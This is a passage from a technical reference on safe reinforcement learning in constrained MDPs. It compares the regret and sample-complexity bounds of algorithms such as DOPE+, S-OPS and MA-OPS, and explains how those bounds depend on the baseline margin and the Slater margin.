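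| Algorithm | Leading term | Additive term | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues, 2021) | H³√(S³AK)/d | H⁵S³A/d² | Finite |
| DOPE (Bura and colleagues) | H³√(S²AK)/d | H⁹S⁴A/d² | Finite |
| DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues) | H^2.5 √(S²AK)/d | H⁵S³A/d² | Finite |
| S-OPS (Zuo and Stradi) | H³√(S²AK)/d | H⁴S³A/d | Finite, rewards may change arbitrarily |
| OPLB-SP (Kitamura and colleagues) | √(m³K)/d | m²/d² | Linear bandit |
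| OPSE-LCMDP (Kitamura and colleagues) | H⁴√(m⁵K)/d | m³H⁴/d² | Linear CMDP |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues | H²√(m³K)/d | none | Linear, limit on each step |

The S-OPS row comes from Zuo and Stradi's newer analysis of the algorithm by Stradi and colleagues. Zuo and Stradi count a state separately for each step at which it can occur, so the table replaces their number of states with HS.

Every leading term contains 1/d. In 2025, Kitamura and colleagues listed it as an open question whether any algorithm could avoid this factor.

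The additive terms are easy to overlook because the main theorem for DOPE shows only the leading term, and Bura and colleagues note beside their comparison of algorithms that they omit terms independent of K. The additive term in the table comes from the end of their proof. With 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and d = 0.1, this term is about 10¹⁴, and the full bound is uninformative until K exceeds 12 trillion.

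### From a bound to a number of episodes

A regret bound is informative only when it is below HK, so a useful first check is the break-even K, where the two are equal. The calculations here are original to this reference and ignore constants and logarithms.

For DOPE+, the condition is

H^2.5 S√(AK)/d + H⁵S³A/d² < HK.

Write μ = d/H for the normalised margin and divide both sides by HK:

S√(HA)/(μ√K) + H²S³A/(μ²K) < 1.

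K now appears only in the combination x = μ√K. Substituting x gives a quadratic,

x² − S√(HA) x − H²S³A = 0,

and the break-even point is K = x²/μ². The solution x depends on the size of the problem but not on the margin, so halving the margin always quadruples the break-even K.

With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the quadratic is x² − 22.4x − 25,000 = 0, which gives x of about 170. The running example's baseline has a margin of 0.1, so μ is 0.01 and the bound breaks even after about 290 million episodes. If the baseline had the Slater margin of 1.5, μ would be 0.15 and the bound would break even after 1.3 million episodes.

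| Terms included | d = 0.1 | d = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading term only | 5 million | 22,000 |
| Full theorem | 290 million | 1.3 million |
| Sum of the lemmas in the proof | 17 million | 270,000 |

Leaving out the additive term makes the guarantee look almost 60 times faster than it is. The first row of the table has the same formula as the waiting phase, H³S²A/d², so after that many episodes the learner may have run only the baseline.

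The last row shows that the theorem states a looser bound than its proof supports. In their lemmas, Yu and colleagues bound the loss during the wait by H⁴S²A/d² and the other additive losses by H⁴S³A/d. They then combine the two into the larger but simpler H⁵S³A/d². For a small margin, it is worth adding the two lemma bounds instead.

By the same method, OptPess-LP breaks even after about 650 million episodes when the baseline's safety margin d is 0.1, compared with 290 million for DOPE+. Raising the margin to 0.15 would also bring OptPess-LP down to 290 million, so a safer baseline would save as many episodes as switching to DOPE+.

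A decent baseline calls for a stricter test. If the baseline earns 2 less per episode than the best policy, running it for K episodes gives a regret of 2K, so a regret bound guarantees an improvement only when it is below 2K. The DOPE+ bound falls below 2K after 1.7 billion episodes at d = 0.1 and 7.6 million at d = 1.5.

These counts are useful for comparing margins and algorithms but not for predicting when learning will succeed. The lemmas for DOPE+ omit logarithms raised to the third or fourth power. At 290 million episodes and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 27 and its cube is about 20,000, so the proven guarantee starts far later than the counts in the table. But the bounds cover the worst problem of a given size, and an algorithm may do much better on a particular one.

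### What the experiments measured

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on the three-state and media-streaming problems described above, and on an inventory problem in which a shop buys and stores up to six items over a seven-day week. In the inventory problem, regret changed from linear to square-root growth when the planned wait ended. DOPE had zero violation in all three problems. The paper gives the baseline's cost as a fifth of the budget in some places and a tenth in others, but the margin was large either way.

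The waiting-phase formulas help explain why OptPess-LP did so badly on media streaming. That problem has 21 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and a margin of 4 if the baseline used a fifth of the budget. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 550,000 waiting episodes for DOPE and 46 million for OptPess-LP. DOPE's formula gives only about 4,000 for the three-state problem, despite its smaller margin, because the wait grows with the square of the number of states.

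Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified three-state problem with H = 30, over 200,000 episodes and 5 runs. One action has a cost of 1 and a reward between 1/3 and 1, depending on the state, and the other has zero cost and zero reward. The budget was 18, and the baselines were random policies with an expected cost below 15, so their margin d was at least 3. Always taking the zero-cost action leaves the whole budget unused, so ρ was 18. DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither exceeded the budget.

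Two features of this experiment limit what can be concluded from it about the margin. The plots begin only once the linear program has a solution, so they omit the waiting phase, which is the source of the 1/d² term. At d = 3, the formula for that phase gives 54,000 episodes for DOPE+ and 1.6 million for DOPE, again without constants. The experiment must also have used much smaller allowances than the theorem does. One term of the theorem's allowance is 10⁴H²S² ln²(HSAK/δ), divided by a number of visits that cannot exceed 200,000. With the experiment's δ of 0.01, this comes to nearly 200,000 per step, so no policy could fit a budget of 18. The absence of violations is therefore evidence about a less cautious version of DOPE+, which the proof does not cover.

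Kitamura and colleagues ran OPSE-LCMDP with 10 random seeds on small random problems, a version of media streaming, and linear problems with 100 states and 5 features, all with H = 4. The algorithm had sublinear regret and zero violation throughout, and it stopped running the baseline after roughly 10,000 episodes. They did not run DOPE on the 100-state problems because its linear program would have needed matrices with at least 10¹⁰ entries. They set OPSE-LCMDP's constants by hand, and in the small random problems they used a multiplier of 1 on the cost width, where the theory requires a value of order mH = 20.

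None of the three papers isolates the effect of the margin. Only Bura and colleagues deliberately compared different baselines, and with DOPE, those with smaller margins led to lower regret. But each baseline was the best policy for a smaller budget, so those with smaller margins also earned more reward.

A rough calculation, original to this reference, shows how much this can matter. Suppose each extra unit of budget adds s in reward. A baseline that is optimal for its own cost then loses about s × d per episode. If the learner runs it in a fraction w/d of episodes, the average loss is s × w, which doesn't depend on the margin. A large margin then helps only by reducing the total loss during the wait, which scales as 1/d instead of 1/d². The published bounds count a loss of up to H for every baseline episode, so they are most accurate for a baseline that is close to the budget and poor at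 the task.

To isolate the margin's effect, an experiment would have to vary the baseline's cost while holding its reward and the budget fixed. The three-state problem would allow this if it had another action with cost 1 and reward 0 that otherwise behaved like the free action. A baseline that sometimes took this action instead of the free one would earn the same reward with a smaller margin. The plots would also need to include the waiting phase.

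## Which part of the cost no algorithm can avoid

Every algorithm compared so far has a regret bound with a factor of 1/d in its leading term. Each of these is an upper bound for one algorithm, so a better algorithm might still avoid the factor. A lower bound can rule this out by proving that every algorithm with a given safety guarantee has at least a certain amount of regret on some problem.

Each proof below compares two versions of a bandit problem that differ only in the costs of one or two actions. The learner needs many observations to tell the versions apart. Until then, it has to act in a way that is acceptable in both, which loses reward in at least one. Bandits are CMDPs with H = 1, so the lower bounds also hold for CMDP algorithms.

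### A lower bound of 1/d²

Pacchiano and colleagues proved that no algorithm for a bandit with n actions can guarantee regret below the larger of √((n − 1)K)/27 and 1/(6d²), once K is large enough. The 1/d² term comes from the constraint, while the √K term comes from having to learn which action is best and applies even if no action counts toward the constraint.

Three actions matter in their hard problem. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, these are:

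| Action | Reward | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1/8 | τ − d |
| Rewarding action | 1 | τ + 2d |
| Uncertain action | 1/2 | τ + 2d or τ − d |

If the uncertain action has cost τ + 2d, it is useless, because the rewarding action has the same cost and gives twice the reward. The best policy then takes the rewarding action a third of the time and the baseline action otherwise, and earns an average reward of 0.42. If the uncertain action has cost τ − d, it should replace the baseline action in this mixture, which raises the average reward to 0.67.

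The learner therefore has to find out which cost is the true one. The two possible costs differ by 3d, and each observed cost has a standard deviation of 1, so telling them apart takes at least about 1/(9d²) runs of the uncertain action. If that action turns out to be useless, each of these runs loses 1/2 because it replaced a run of the rewarding action.

When the uncertain action is the costly one, no action costs less than τ − d, so ρ = d. The result therefore doesn't cover problems with much safer policies. Zuo and Stradi point out that the later proof in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* also has ρ = d. In the other version of the problem, Pacchiano and colleagues list another action with zero cost, which would make ρ = τ. This is presumably a misprint, because the argument works only if that action looks the same in both versions.

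The lower bound is also smaller than the upper bound, √K/d. For K = 1,000,000 and d = 0.1, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 1,000 and the upper bound is 10,000.

### A lower bound of √K/ρ

Stradi and colleagues found a loss that grows with K and depends on a margin. Their problem has a budget of 1/2 and two actions. The safe action has no reward and an average cost of 1/2 − ρ. The other action has a reward of 1/2 and an average cost of either 1/2, which is within the budget, or 1/2 + ε, which exceeds it. Each observed cost is 0 or 1.

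In the proof, ε is about 0.35/√K. After K observations, an estimated cost still has a typical error of about 0.5/√K, so even at the end of the run the learner cannot reliably tell whether the rewarding action is allowed. To be safe, it has to run the safe action with probability at least ε/(ε + ρ) in every episode. If the rewarding action was allowed all along, each run of the safe action loses 1/2 unnecessarily, for a total loss of about 0.18√K/ρ. The formal bound has a smaller constant, 0.04, and holds with probability close to 3/4.

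For K = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1, ε is about 0.00035. The learner runs the safe action in 0.35% of episodes and loses about 1,800 in total reward. If it always ran the rewarding action, its total positive violation would be at most about 350.

The bound applies to every algorithm whose positive violation grows more slowly than √K, so tolerating a few small violations does not remove the factor 1/ρ. An algorithm can avoid this factor by tolerating violation of order √K. SV-OPS, another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, does this, and its bounds on regret and positive violation both grow as √K and do not depend on a margin.

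Stradi and colleagues study problems in which rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but in the hard problem they use to prove their lower bound, the rewards are fixed and only the costs are random. The bound therefore also holds for ordinary reinforcement learning.

This partly answers the question that Kitamura and colleagues left open in 2025, whether any algorithm can avoid the factor 1/d on √K. No algorithm can when the baseline is already the safest policy, because ρ then equals d. Kitamura and colleagues assume known costs in their linear CMDPs, whereas the costs here are unknown. A small change, original to this reference, removes this difference by making each action lead to one of two states, one with cost 1 and the other with cost 0, with the same probabilities as before. The learner then knows the costs but has to estimate the transitions.

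### A lower bound of 1/(dρ)

The two-action problem has no separate baseline, so it cannot show what a small d costs when ρ is large. Zuo and Stradi add a third action with a known cost of 1/2 − d to serve as the baseline. They prove that every zero-violation algorithm has regret of at least order

√K/ρ + 1/(dρ)

on some problem with the given margins, for ρ up to 1/8 and K of at least 1/(dρ). For the √K/ρ term they reuse the argument above. For the 1/(dρ) term they need a different problem.

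The baseline has a reward of 0, and the other two actions each have a reward of 1. One of those two has a cost of 1/2 − ρ and the other has a cost of 1/2 + 2ρ, but the learner doesn't know which is which. If ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the baseline has a cost of 0.49 and the other two actions have costs of 0.4 and 0.7.

A policy that is safe in both versions can give the two rewarding actions a combined probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d), which is one sixth here. If the learner splits that sixth equally, the two actions have an average cost of 0.55, and the policy's expected cost is 5/6 × 0.49 + 1/6 × 0.55 = 0.5. The learner plays the baseline in the other five sixths of episodes and loses 1 in each.

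The costs of the rewarding actions differ by 3ρ, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ρ² observations to tell which action is safe. A small d limits how often it can collect one, to a fraction of order d/ρ of the episodes. The search therefore takes on the order of

(1/ρ²) × (ρ/d) = 1/(dρ)

episodes, and the learner loses most of the available reward throughout. With the numbers above, 1/(dρ) is 1,000, while 1/d² is 10,000.

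The rewards are again fixed, so neither term depends on rewards changing over time. The result also agrees with the 1/d² bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, because 1/(dρ) equals 1/d² when ρ = d.

The baseline margin d appears only in the term of the lower bound that does not grow with K. If an algorithm matched this bound, a small d would add only a fixed loss, and only a small ρ would slow learning for the whole run. Zuo and Stradi match the bound by first improving the analysis of S-OPS, the algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, and then building a new algorithm around it.

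### S-OPS: search optimistically, then mix for safety

OptPess-LP and its successors search only among policies they can already certify. S-OPS searches more widely and makes the result safe afterwards by mixing it with the baseline. Each episode has four steps:

1. S-OPS picks a candidate from the policies whose optimistic cost fits the budget. This cost uses the estimated costs minus their confidence widths and any transition model consistent with the data.
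2. It computes the candidate's pessimistic cost w, capped at H. For each state and action, it uses the highest probability of a visit that any plausible transition model allows.
3. If w is at most τ, it runs the candidate. Otherwise it runs the baseline with probability λ = (w − τ)/(w − c0) and the candidate with probability 1 − λ.
4. It updates its estimates with the new data.

When the confidence widths hold, the set in step 1 always contains the best allowed policy. It also contains unsafe policies, which is why the mixing in step 3 is necessary. The mixture's expected cost is at most

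λc0 + (1 − λ)w = w − λ(w − c0) = τ.

With several constraints, S-OPS computes λ for each one that w exceeds and uses the largest value.

For the earlier candidate with a pessimistic cost of 2.4, λ is 0.8. Before the first episode of the running example there are no data, so w = H = 10 and λ = 8/8.1, or 98.8%. S-OPS therefore runs an untested policy with a probability of 1.2% in the first episode and needs no waiting phase. The probability of running the candidate never falls below d/H, which is 1% here.

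Because rewards may change arbitrarily, S-OPS doesn't rely on average past rewards to choose its candidate. It uses losses, which are high when rewards are low. After each episode, it divides the loss observed in each state by the sum of a small constant and an upper bound on the probability of that visit, so that rare visits count for more. It then uses online mirror descent to shift the candidate's probabilities away from actions with high estimated losses and move to the nearest policy that still satisfies the optimistic constraint.

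### Why the dependence fell from 1/d² to 1/d

For d below 1, Stradi and colleagues proved that S-OPS has regret of order √K/d². Zuo and Stradi lowered this to √K/d for essentially the same algorithm.

Let e = w − τ be the amount by which the candidate's pessimistic cost exceeds the budget. The mixing rule can be rearranged as

λ = (1 − λ)e/d.

For example, w = 2.4 gives (0.2 × 0.4)/0.1 = 0.8, as before. The regret from running the baseline is at most H times the sum of λ over all episodes, so the task is to bound that sum.

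The excess e shrinks only as the learner gathers data about the candidate, which may run in as small a fraction as d/H of the episodes. The original proof assumed this lowest rate throughout, which introduced a second factor of H/d. Zuo and Stradi instead keep the factor 1 − λ in the sum. When the candidate rarely runs, e shrinks slowly, but 1 − λ is also small. The product (1 − λ)e weights the excess by how often the learner runs the candidate and obtains data. Its sum over K episodes is of order √K, with no dependence on d.

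A simplified count, original to this reference, shows the effect. Suppose e is 1/√n after n runs of the candidate. The mixing rule then gives an average of λ/(1 − λ) = e/d baseline episodes per candidate run. Over n candidate runs, these add up to about 2√n/d baseline episodes, and n cannot exceed K. With d = 0.1 and K = 1,000,000 episodes, the baseline uses at most 20,000, or 2%.

A small d also makes the loss estimates less reliable, because S-OPS collects data on the candidate's rewards only when it runs the candidate. Zuo and Stradi show that this effect, too, adds only a factor of 1/d.

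### MA-OPS: find a safer baseline first

S-OPS still depends on the baseline it receives. MA-OPS, the new algorithm by Zuo and Stradi, first searches for a policy with a larger margin, then runs S-OPS with that policy as the baseline. The search must also be safe, so it uses the same mixing rule with the user's original baseline.

The search begins with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Because nothing is known about this policy, its pessimistic cost is H. MA-OPS mixes it with the baseline until the random policy has run once. It then repeats these steps:

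1. It solves a linear program for the policy with the largest margin under optimistic estimates of costs and transitions. When the widths hold, this optimistic margin is at least ρ.
2. If the user's baseline has at least half the optimistic margin, the search ends and MA-OPS keeps that baseline.
3. Otherwise it computes the new policy's pessimistic cost w and guaranteed margin τ − w. If this is at least half the optimistic margin, the search ends and the new policy becomes the baseline, with w as its stated cost.
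4. If neither test succeeds, it mixes the new policy with the user's baseline by the S-OPS rule until the new policy has run once. It then updates its estimates and returns to step 1.

Suppose the optimistic margin in the running example is 1.9 and the new policy's pessimistic cost is 1.2. The guaranteed margin is then 0.8, which is less than half of 1.9, so the search continues. But the policy is already certified as safe, so MA-OPS can run it without the baseline. Later the optimistic margin falls to 1.7 and the guaranteed margin rises to 0.9. That is more than half of 1.7, so the search ends with a baseline whose margin is at least 0.9 instead of 0.1.

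The optimistic margin is necessary because ρ is unknown. If MA-OPS compared a policy's margin with an underestimate of ρ, it could stop too early. Since the optimistic margin is at least ρ, a policy that reaches half of it has a margin of at least ρ/2.

The length of the search follows from the gap between the optimistic and guaranteed margins. While the search continues, this gap is more than ρ/2. Zuo and Stradi show that the gaps over n exploratory runs add up to at most about B√n, where B depends on the size of the problem. Therefore

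nρ/2 < B√n,

which gives n < 4B²/ρ². The gaps then add up to less than 2B²/ρ. Before each exploratory run, the mixing rule requires an average of at most gap/d baseline episodes, so there are about 2B²/(dρ) of these in total. Because d is at most ρ, the whole search takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes. The hard problem led to the same count, from the same two limits: the number of observations needed and the rate at which a safe learner can collect them.

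After the search, S-OPS has a baseline with a margin of at least ρ/2, and its regret is of order √K/ρ. The total for MA-OPS is

Õ( √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) ),

which matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. MA-OPS splits the failure probability δ equally between the search and S-OPS, so zero violation holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, also finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, but it starts without a baseline and may break the budget during the search.

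MA-OPS discards a lot of data. It updates its estimates only after exploratory runs, and S-OPS starts again from zero observations when the search ends. Zuo and Stradi report no experiments, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

### How much a larger ρ helps

The next table shows the bounds for K = 1,000,000 and ρ = 1.5, without constants, logarithms or factors for the size of the problem.

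| Baseline margin d | √K/d | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 667 | 667 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 673 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 733 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,333 |

At the running example's margin of 0.1, the search accounts for only 7 of the 673. However, the search is only guaranteed to find a policy whose margin is at least half of ρ. If the new baseline had a margin of 0.75, the √K term would rise from 667 to 1,333. If the safest policy also had a margin of 0.1, the right-hand formula would give 10,100, and no algorithm could improve on that by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

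The size of the problem changes these figures considerably. For a CMDP with S states, A actions and H steps, the full bound for MA-OPS is of order

H³S√(AK)/ρ + H⁵S³A/(dρ).

With 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, d = 0.1 and ρ = 1.5, the MA-OPS bound falls below HK after about 19 million episodes, compared with 55 million for S-OPS and 290 million for DOPE+. As with DOPE+, the proof for MA-OPS supports a tighter bound than its theorem states. Adding the separate bounds for the search and for S-OPS lowers the MA-OPS figure to about 4.5 million, compared with 17 million for the tighter DOPE+ bound. These break-even counts were calculated for this reference and ignore constants and logarithms.

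The MA-OPS search takes on the order of H⁴S²A/(dρ) episodes, or 3.3 million in this example, of which about 220,000 are exploratory. The formula for the waiting phase of DOPE+, H³S²A/d², gives 5 million. The MA-OPS formula has an extra factor of H and replaces one d with ρ, so the search is shorter than the waiting phase only if ρ is more than H times d. With ρ = 0.5, the search would take 10 million episodes. Zuo and Stradi prove their lower bound for one step and three actions, so only the dependence on K, d and ρ is known to be optimal. It might be possible to reduce the powers of H and S.

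A safer baseline may also be worse at the task, and the search for it ignores reward. In a simple calculation original to this reference, the baseline's share is roughly proportional to one over its margin, so the total loss from baseline episodes is roughly proportional to the reward lost per baseline episode divided by the margin. If the user's baseline earns 0.2 less than the best policy and has a margin of 0.1, this ratio is 2. If the safest policy earns 6 less than the best policy and has a margin of 1.5, the ratio is 4, and switching to it would roughly double the loss from baseline episodes. A user whose baseline performs well but has a small margin should therefore compare the two ratios, if rough estimates are available, before choosing MA-OPS over S-OPS.

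### The best policy's own margin

A third margin is easy to confuse with d and ρ. It is the distance between the budget and the cost of the best allowed policy:

Δ = τ − C(π*).

The best policy's margin, Δ, cannot exceed ρ, but it may be larger or smaller than the baseline's margin, d. In the running example, d is 0.1. The best policy could have a cost of 1.7, which gives Δ = 0.3, or it could use the whole budget, which gives Δ = 0.

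*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies how regret depends on Δ. Each action must meet the limit on its own, so the learner cannot offset a high-cost action with a low-cost one by randomising. A zero-cost action is always available, which gives the learner a safe starting point with a margin equal to the entire budget. Despite this large margin, the paper's regret bound is of order √K only if the learner knows a positive lower bound on Δ. If Δ is zero or unknown, the bound is of order K^(2/3). For a million rounds, √K is 1,000 and K^(2/3) is 10,000.

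Safe-LUCB begins with random actions from a small set that is safe for every possible value of the unknown parameters. It then chooses optimistically among the actions it can certify as safe. If Δ is positive, it can certify the best action once the confidence width falls below Δ. This takes a number of random rounds proportional to 1/Δ², up to logarithmic factors. After that, it learns as fast as it would without a constraint.

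If Δ is zero, no finite number of random rounds can certify the best action. After n random rounds the width is about 1/√n, and the learner may lose about that much in each remaining round. The total loss is roughly n + K/√n, which is lowest when n is of order K^(2/3). A tiny positive Δ helps little. With K = 1,000,000 rounds and Δ = 0.01, certifying the best action takes about 1/Δ² = 10,000 random rounds, as many as the algorithm would use for Δ = 0.

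Amani and colleagues propose a variant, GSLUCB, that estimates Δ during the random rounds and stops them early if the estimate is large. It did better in their simulations, but they did not prove a better bound for it. They left open whether K^(2/3) could be improved when Δ is zero. Pacchiano and colleagues mention an algorithm by Moradipari and colleagues for a closely related problem. Its regret is of order √K/τ and does not depend on Δ, which suggests that the K^(2/3) rate comes from exploring at random and not from the constraint.

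The hard problems in this section have different values of Δ. In the problem used to prove the √K/ρ bound, the best action costs exactly the budget, so Δ = 0. If it cost clearly less than the budget, the learner could eventually certify it as safe and stop running the known safe action, just as regret stopped growing in the two-policy example when the best policy cost τ − 0.05. In the problem used to prove the 1/(dρ) bound, the best policy has Δ = ρ, the largest possible value. Even so, a learner with a tight baseline needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes to identify that policy.

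## How many samples it takes to return a policy that meets the budget exactly

An engineer with a driving simulator can crash the simulated car as often as necessary, so neither regret nor violations during training matter. Only the policy that goes onto the road has to be safe. The learner therefore has to return a good policy that meets the budget, using as few samples as possible. It needs no baseline policy to do this, so the number of samples it needs depends on the Slater margin ρ and not on the baseline margin d.

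### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, answer this question for a learner with a simulator. The learner can query any state and action, however unsafe, and receives a random next state. It knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities. The problem continues forever, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of the horizon H, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to H = 10. The policy's total utility must be at least b, which the formulas below convert into a cost budget.

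With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy π̂ must earn at least R(π*) − ε. There are two standards for its cost:

- relaxed feasibility: C(π̂) ≤ τ + ε;
- strict feasibility: C(π̂) ≤ τ.

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the algorithm by Vaswani and colleagues needs SAH³/ε² queries for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on either count by more than such factors.

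The ratio of the two counts is (H/ρ)², the inverse square of the normalised margin. The table shows the counts for 5 states, 2 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| Slater margin ρ | Relaxed | Strict | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1 million | 44 million | 44 |
| 1 | 1 million | 100 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 10 billion | 10,000 |

The running example, with its Slater margin of 1.5, is in the first row.

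### Tighten the budget, then solve the estimated problem

The algorithm has five steps:

1. It queries every state and action N times and estimates the probability of each next state by its frequency.
2. It adds a small random amount to each reward, so that no two actions are exactly tied.
3. It lowers the budget from τ to τ − Δ. For relaxed feasibility, it raises the budget instead.
4. It solves the estimated problem with the new budget by a primal-dual method.
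5. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies found in step 4.

The primal-dual method gives cost a weight λ. In each round it finds the policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost, which is an ordinary planning problem without a constraint. It then raises λ if that policy's estimated cost is over the new budget and lowers λ if it is under. Suppose the budget is 2.0, the best policy at λ = 1.2 has a cost of 3.0, and the best policy at λ = 1.3 has a cost of 1.0. The weight then keeps moving back and forth between these values, and the average cost of the policies approaches 2.0.

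This method also saves samples. Vaswani and colleagues note that with an arbitrary planner, the known bound for relaxed feasibility grows as S²A, because the learner must estimate every transition probability accurately. Their algorithm rounds the Lagrange multipliers to a grid, so it can produce only a limited set of policies, and the estimates need to be accurate only for those.

The cost guarantee applies to the mixture, so the user has to draw a new policy for each episode. A user who draws once and keeps the result could be left with the policy whose cost is 3.0.

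### Why the count grows as 1/ρ²

If the estimated cost of every relevant policy is within Δ of its true cost, then a policy that meets the lowered budget τ − Δ in the estimated problem has a true cost of at most τ, so it does not violate the original budget.

Lowering the budget also costs some reward, because the best policy π* may no longer fit. If π* uses the whole budget, its estimated cost can be as high as τ + Δ, which is 2Δ too much. Liu, Li and Yang bound the loss by mixing π* with the safest policy, whose cost is τ − ρ. If the mixture runs the safest policy with probability x, its true cost is at most τ − xρ. With x = 2Δ/ρ, this is τ − 2Δ, so the mixture is certain to fit the lowered budget in the estimated problem. Each use of the safest policy loses at most H in reward, for an average loss of at most 2ΔH/ρ. To keep this below ε, the learner can lower the budget by no more than

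Δ = ερ/(2H).

The estimates must be at least this accurate. After N queries of every state and action, the error in a policy's estimated cost is of order √(H³/N). Setting this equal to Δ gives

N = H³/Δ² = 4H⁵/(ε²ρ²),

and multiplying by SA gives the strict count. A small margin thus forces the learner to measure costs more precisely, and precision costs samples quadratically.

Under relaxed feasibility, the learner can raise the budget by a fraction of ε so that π* still meets it despite estimation error. The learner doesn't need a safer policy to mix with, so an accuracy of order ε is enough, whatever the value of ρ.

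In the running example with ε = 0.1, Δ is 0.0075 and the lowered budget is 1.9925. Vaswani and colleagues use more cautious constants. Their theorem lowers the budget by ερ/(20H), but their proof uses ερ/(40H), so an implementation should follow the proof. The proof also requires the error in the returned policy's cost to be below ερ/(50H), whereas an error of ε/8 is enough for relaxed feasibility. With these constants, each ratio in the table would be about 39 times as large.

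The lowered budget protects only against sampling error. If the simulator understates the policy's cost by 0.05, the real cost may be 2.05, no matter how many queries the learner makes. At this level of precision, simulator errors may well matter more than having too few samples.

The factor H/ρ is a worst-case value for how much reward one extra unit of budget can add. In the proof by Vaswani and colleagues, tightening the budget reduces the reward by at most 2Δλ*, where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier in the estimated problem. They bound λ* by roughly 2H/ρ, but its actual value may be far lower. In a calculation original to this reference, if λ* is 2, the learner can lower the budget by 0.025 and still lose no more than 0.1 in reward. That is over three times the 0.0075 above, so the learner would need about 11 times fewer samples. If the budget isn't binding, λ* is zero and tightening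 doesn't reduce the reward.

Computing time depends more strongly on ρ than the number of samples does. The number of pricing rounds, which all reuse the same data, scales as H⁶/(ρ⁴ε²). Reducing ρ from 1 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the samples by 100 and the rounds by 10,000.

### The hard problem behind the lower bound

The lower bound for relaxed feasibility comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. If every policy meets the budget, the problem is unconstrained, and any algorithm needs SAH³/ε² queries in the worst case.

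For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues first explain the idea with two actions. One has a reward of H and a cost of τ + ρ, and the other has no reward and a cost of τ − ρ. The best policy takes each action half the time and earns H/2. Now suppose the learner overestimates the safe action's cost by a small amount e. To be sure of meeting the budget, it has to take the safe action with probability

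ρ/(2ρ − e) ≈ 1/2 + e/(4ρ),

which loses about He/(4ρ) in reward. With H = 10 and e = 0.01, the loss is about 0.017 if ρ = 1.5 and 0.26 if ρ = 0.1. For a loss of at most ε, the error e has to be of order ερ/H.

The full proof turns this into a problem with many states. From the start, the learner can follow a path to any one of S + 1 branches. Each branch offers two options:

- a safe state with no reward and a total cost of τ − ρ;
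- a working state that earns 1 per step until the process drops out of it, with a total cost slightly above the budget, by an amount of order ρ.

A longer stay in the working state raises the reward and lowers the total cost. In one version of the problem, a known reference branch has the longest expected stay. In each of the other versions, one action in another branch gives a slightly longer stay. There are SA such actions across these versions, and the learner isn't told which, if any, is better than the reference.

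The better action directly raises total reward and lowers total cost by only about ερ/H. This gain in reward is negligible when ρ is much smaller than H, but the lower cost lets the policy use the working state more often, by a share of order (ερ/H)/ρ = ε/H. Each use adds about H to the reward, so the reward rises by about ε. A learner that misses the better action therefore fails the accuracy requirement.

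Detecting a difference of ερ/H takes on the order of H³/(ερ/H)² = H⁵/(ε²ρ²) queries, and the learner has to check all SA actions. Under relaxed feasibility, the learner could skip this search because a policy may exceed the budget by ε, which is far more than the better action saves.

The number of samples needed therefore depends on ρ even when the learner is allowed to sample unsafely. The regret bounds imply the same dependence, since a regret of √K/ρ over K episodes means an average loss of ε when K = 1/(ε²ρ²).

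An earlier algorithm by Bai and colleagues has a strict bound of SAH²/(ε²ρ²), which looks better only because it is stated for total rewards and costs divided by H. Vaswani and colleagues show that without this scaling, H² becomes H⁶, which is one factor of H worse than their own bound.

### Beyond the simulator

In February 2026, Liu, Li and Yang removed the need for a simulator. Their learner plays ordinary episodes of H steps, so it can reach a state only by taking actions that lead there. It uses optimistic estimates for both reward and cost, and for strict feasibility it lowers the budget by ερ/(2H). It updates its transition estimates only when the number of visits to some combination of state, action and step has doubled, which keeps the number of different models small enough for the proof.

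The signed sum of violations over K episodes is then at most of order

√(SAH³K) − KΔ.

The first term comes from underestimated costs and the second from the lowered budget. The second is larger than the first once K exceeds SAH³/Δ², and substituting Δ = ερ/(2H) gives SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes. At that point the average cost of all K policies is within the budget, and the algorithm returns an equal mixture of them. Early policies in the mixture may exceed the budget, but later ones that stay below it offset them. The algorithm therefore can't replace DOPE+ or MA-OPS when the training episodes themselves have to be safe.

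Liu, Li and Yang argue that online learning cannot be easier than learning with a simulator, because a learner with a simulator can imitate any online learner. They therefore reuse the lower bound for discounted problems without a new proof. Imitating one episode takes H queries, so this argument alone gives a lower bound of H⁴ episodes, not H⁵. The missing factor of H would have to come from transition probabilities that differ at every step, which are allowed only in the online setting.

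Some systems run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward and cost per step. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, treat this case by solving a discounted problem with γ very close to 1. Their bounds contain a quantity G in place of the horizon. G is the sum of the bias span, which measures how much the starting state can change total reward or cost in the long run, and the longest expected time before the process settles into the states it keeps revisiting.

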